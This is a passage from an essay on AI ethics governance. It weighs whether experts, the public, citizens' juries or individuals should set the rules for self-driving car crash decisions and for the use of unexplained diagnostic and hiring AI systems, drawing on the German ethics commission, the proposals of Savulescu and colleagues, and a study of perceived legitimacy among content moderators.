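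Defenders of the German commission can answer that it relied on the constitution, not just its members' intuitions. Experts may also know relevant facts and notice contradictions that other people miss. These are reasons to listen to experts, but they don't show that experts should decide. The commission's members could not agree on how the number of people harmed should count, an issue on which the constitution gave less guidance.

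Awad and colleagues also argue that ethicists' rules will be useless if people dislike them so much that they refuse to use the cars. This could happen, but there is little sign of it yet. When Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped their partly self-driving systems in early 2026, they blamed high costs and low demand, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

The first argument for letting experts set the requirements is that survey answers can be unreliable or reflect prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people's answers can change with their mood and the wording of a dilemma. Moral Machine users tended to spare executives over homeless people, and in smaller studies some people discriminated by race or disability. Savulescu and colleagues quote the philosopher John Harris, who finds it "outrageous in the extreme" to let such preferences decide who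 dies.

But this is a reason to ignore only some public preferences. People can also improve their opinions when they have time and good information, as the British jurors did. If experts' intuitions have similar faults, we have reason to question both groups more carefully.

Experts can also argue that a majority should not be able to vote away a minority's rights. This argument is persuasive when a rule moves danger from one group to another, as the age rule does. But someone still has to decide what those rights are. The commission thought human dignity settled the question of age, but it couldn't agree on what dignity required when several lives were already at risk. Experts might also stretch such a broad idea to cover requirements that protect no minority.

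### Filtering opinion through ethical theory

Savulescu and colleagues propose that policymakers use public preferences, but only after screening them for bias and comparing them with the main ethical theories. They first outlined this compromise in 2019.

They start with a large survey and remove unreliable answers. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population. Where possible, they also compare people's answers with their behavior. In an earlier study by the Moral Machine team, 76 percent of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when participants rated how willing they would be to buy each car, one that protected them and their families scored 50 out of 100, and one that might sacrifice them scored 19.

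Next, people compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories. They need not be professional ethicists. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this step with three theories. Their version of Kantianism forbids trading one person's rights for other people's benefit. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Their version of contractualism favours the rule we would choose if we didn't know which person in the crash we would be.

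| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against | For | For | Accept |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, if the age gap is large | Perhaps accept for large gaps |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Only if the disability is very severe | Unresolved |

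The preference about disability comes from a separate study, in which 107 of 109 participants also chose to save five lives over one rather than toss a coin. But most preferred the coin when one patient would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, which German law forbids, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

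One objection is that this filter gives power back to ethicists, because someone has to choose the theories and decide which preferences are prejudices. If two of three theories favour sparing the young, adding two more that demand equal treatment would create a three-to-two majority against it. Savulescu and colleagues suspect that people who want a car to stay on course may be favouring the status quo, but a Kantian might defend the same preference as a refusal to sacrifice bystanders.

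They admit that a relatively small group would make the final policy decisions, and consider this unavoidable for complicated technology. They add that the group could include lay people, it would have to start from public opinion, and its proposals would still go through the democratic process. These limits help, but the group would still have a lot of power. Its members would have less room to choose a convenient answer if they had to publish their theories and tests for bias before seeing the survey results.

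### Whom people accept as judges

If a small group decides, it matters whether people will accept its decisions. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied this in a different field. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, they asked 3,000 US residents who should decide whether social media posts are harmfully misleading.

Each participant saw 20 decision-makers in ten pairs, rated the legitimacy of each on a seven-point scale, and then chose one from each pair. The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with a decision each decision-maker had made. This is a useful test because a rejected job applicant or a patient low on a waiting list is in the same position.

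| Decision-maker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject, with discussion | 4.33 |
| Thirty representative lay people who passed a knowledge test, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts in the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three politically balanced lay people, without a test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Three representative lay people, without a test or discussion | 3.45 |
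| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Participants preferred experts to an ordinary lay panel of the same size, but they rated a larger, tested lay panel that discussed its decisions almost as highly as the experts. When they had to choose between decision-makers, they picked the best lay panels about as often as the best experts. Increasing a lay panel from 30 to 3,000 people made no further difference. Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the opposite.

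The expert panels always had three members, so we don't know how people would have rated 30 experts. A bigger problem is that misleading posts raise questions of fact, such as whether a claimed cure works. A doctor's training helps answer that question, but not whether a car should spare a child over a pensioner, so people may defer to experts less on questions of value.

The algorithm's low rating suggests that people who accept an AI's help may still object to letting it make the final decision, especially when they disagree with it. The experiment gave no accuracy figures, so the rating doesn't show that people would reject an accurate algorithm.

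### Who decides whether to use an unexplained system?

A hospital diagnosing strokes and an employer shortlisting applicants might each have to choose, as the British jurors did, between an AI system that is 95 percent accurate but gives no explanation and one that is 85 percent accurate and gives a partial explanation. The public and experts could divide this decision in several ways.

One option is for experts, courts and legislators to agree on a few protections that no majority could remove, and for the public to decide everything else. German law already has one such protection, since it bans the use of personal features whatever most people prefer.

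The commission's vaccination argument can help test which requirements belong in the floor. If the unexplained system lowers everyone's risk of a wrong diagnosis, even the patients it misdiagnoses had good reason to accept it beforehand. But a system can be more accurate overall and still do worse for one group. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them from a minority. If the explained system makes errors in 15 percent of cases in both groups, it makes 1,500 errors. If the unexplained system makes errors in 4 percent of majority cases and 20 percent of minority cases, it makes only 560. It is about 94 percent accurate overall, but minority patients are worse off than under the explained system.

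A minimum set of rights could forbid the hospital to use that system until its error rate was lower for both groups. The hospital could check the error rates without explaining any diagnosis. If the system passed, the public could choose it for strokes, as most of the British jurors did. In hiring, group error rates won't help an applicant whose CV the system misread, so the minimum set might also need to give her enough information to contest the mistake. If it included Vredenburgh's full right to an explanation, the public could no longer choose the unexplained system. This arrangement narrows the dispute between experts and the public to which rights the minimum set should include.

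Citizens' juries could decide instead. If the British juries' votes had been binding, the hospital could have used the unexplained system, but the rule for the employer would have depended on which jury the government had asked. A small jury could also, by chance, show a clear majority when the public has none. If the public were evenly split between two options and 18 jurors voted independently, there would be almost a one in four chance that at least 12 of them would vote the same way.

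Advisory juries avoid this danger, but a regulator can ignore them or quote only the votes it likes. A law could require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it departed from a jury's recommendation. The law could also make a recommendation binding only when several juries reached it separately and it was consistent with the floor of rights. The votes on strokes might meet those conditions, but the votes on recruitment would not.

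Finally, people could choose for themselves. The German commission opposed forcing people to use self-driving cars merely because they were safer, and wrote that no ethical rule "always places safety before freedom". But a bad driver also endangers other people. Savulescu and colleagues oppose letting people choose their own cars' crash rules because most would protect themselves and their families, which could leave everyone less safe.

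Individual choice is easier to defend for diagnosis than for shortlisting job applicants, because the patient bears most of the risk. If she prefers a doctor's explanation to a more accurate result, she can accept the extra chance of an error. An employer has to compare applicants, and those assessed by different systems may not get equal treatment. Even in medicine, a patient having a stroke may be unable to speak, so someone else has to decide which system the hospital uses in such cases.
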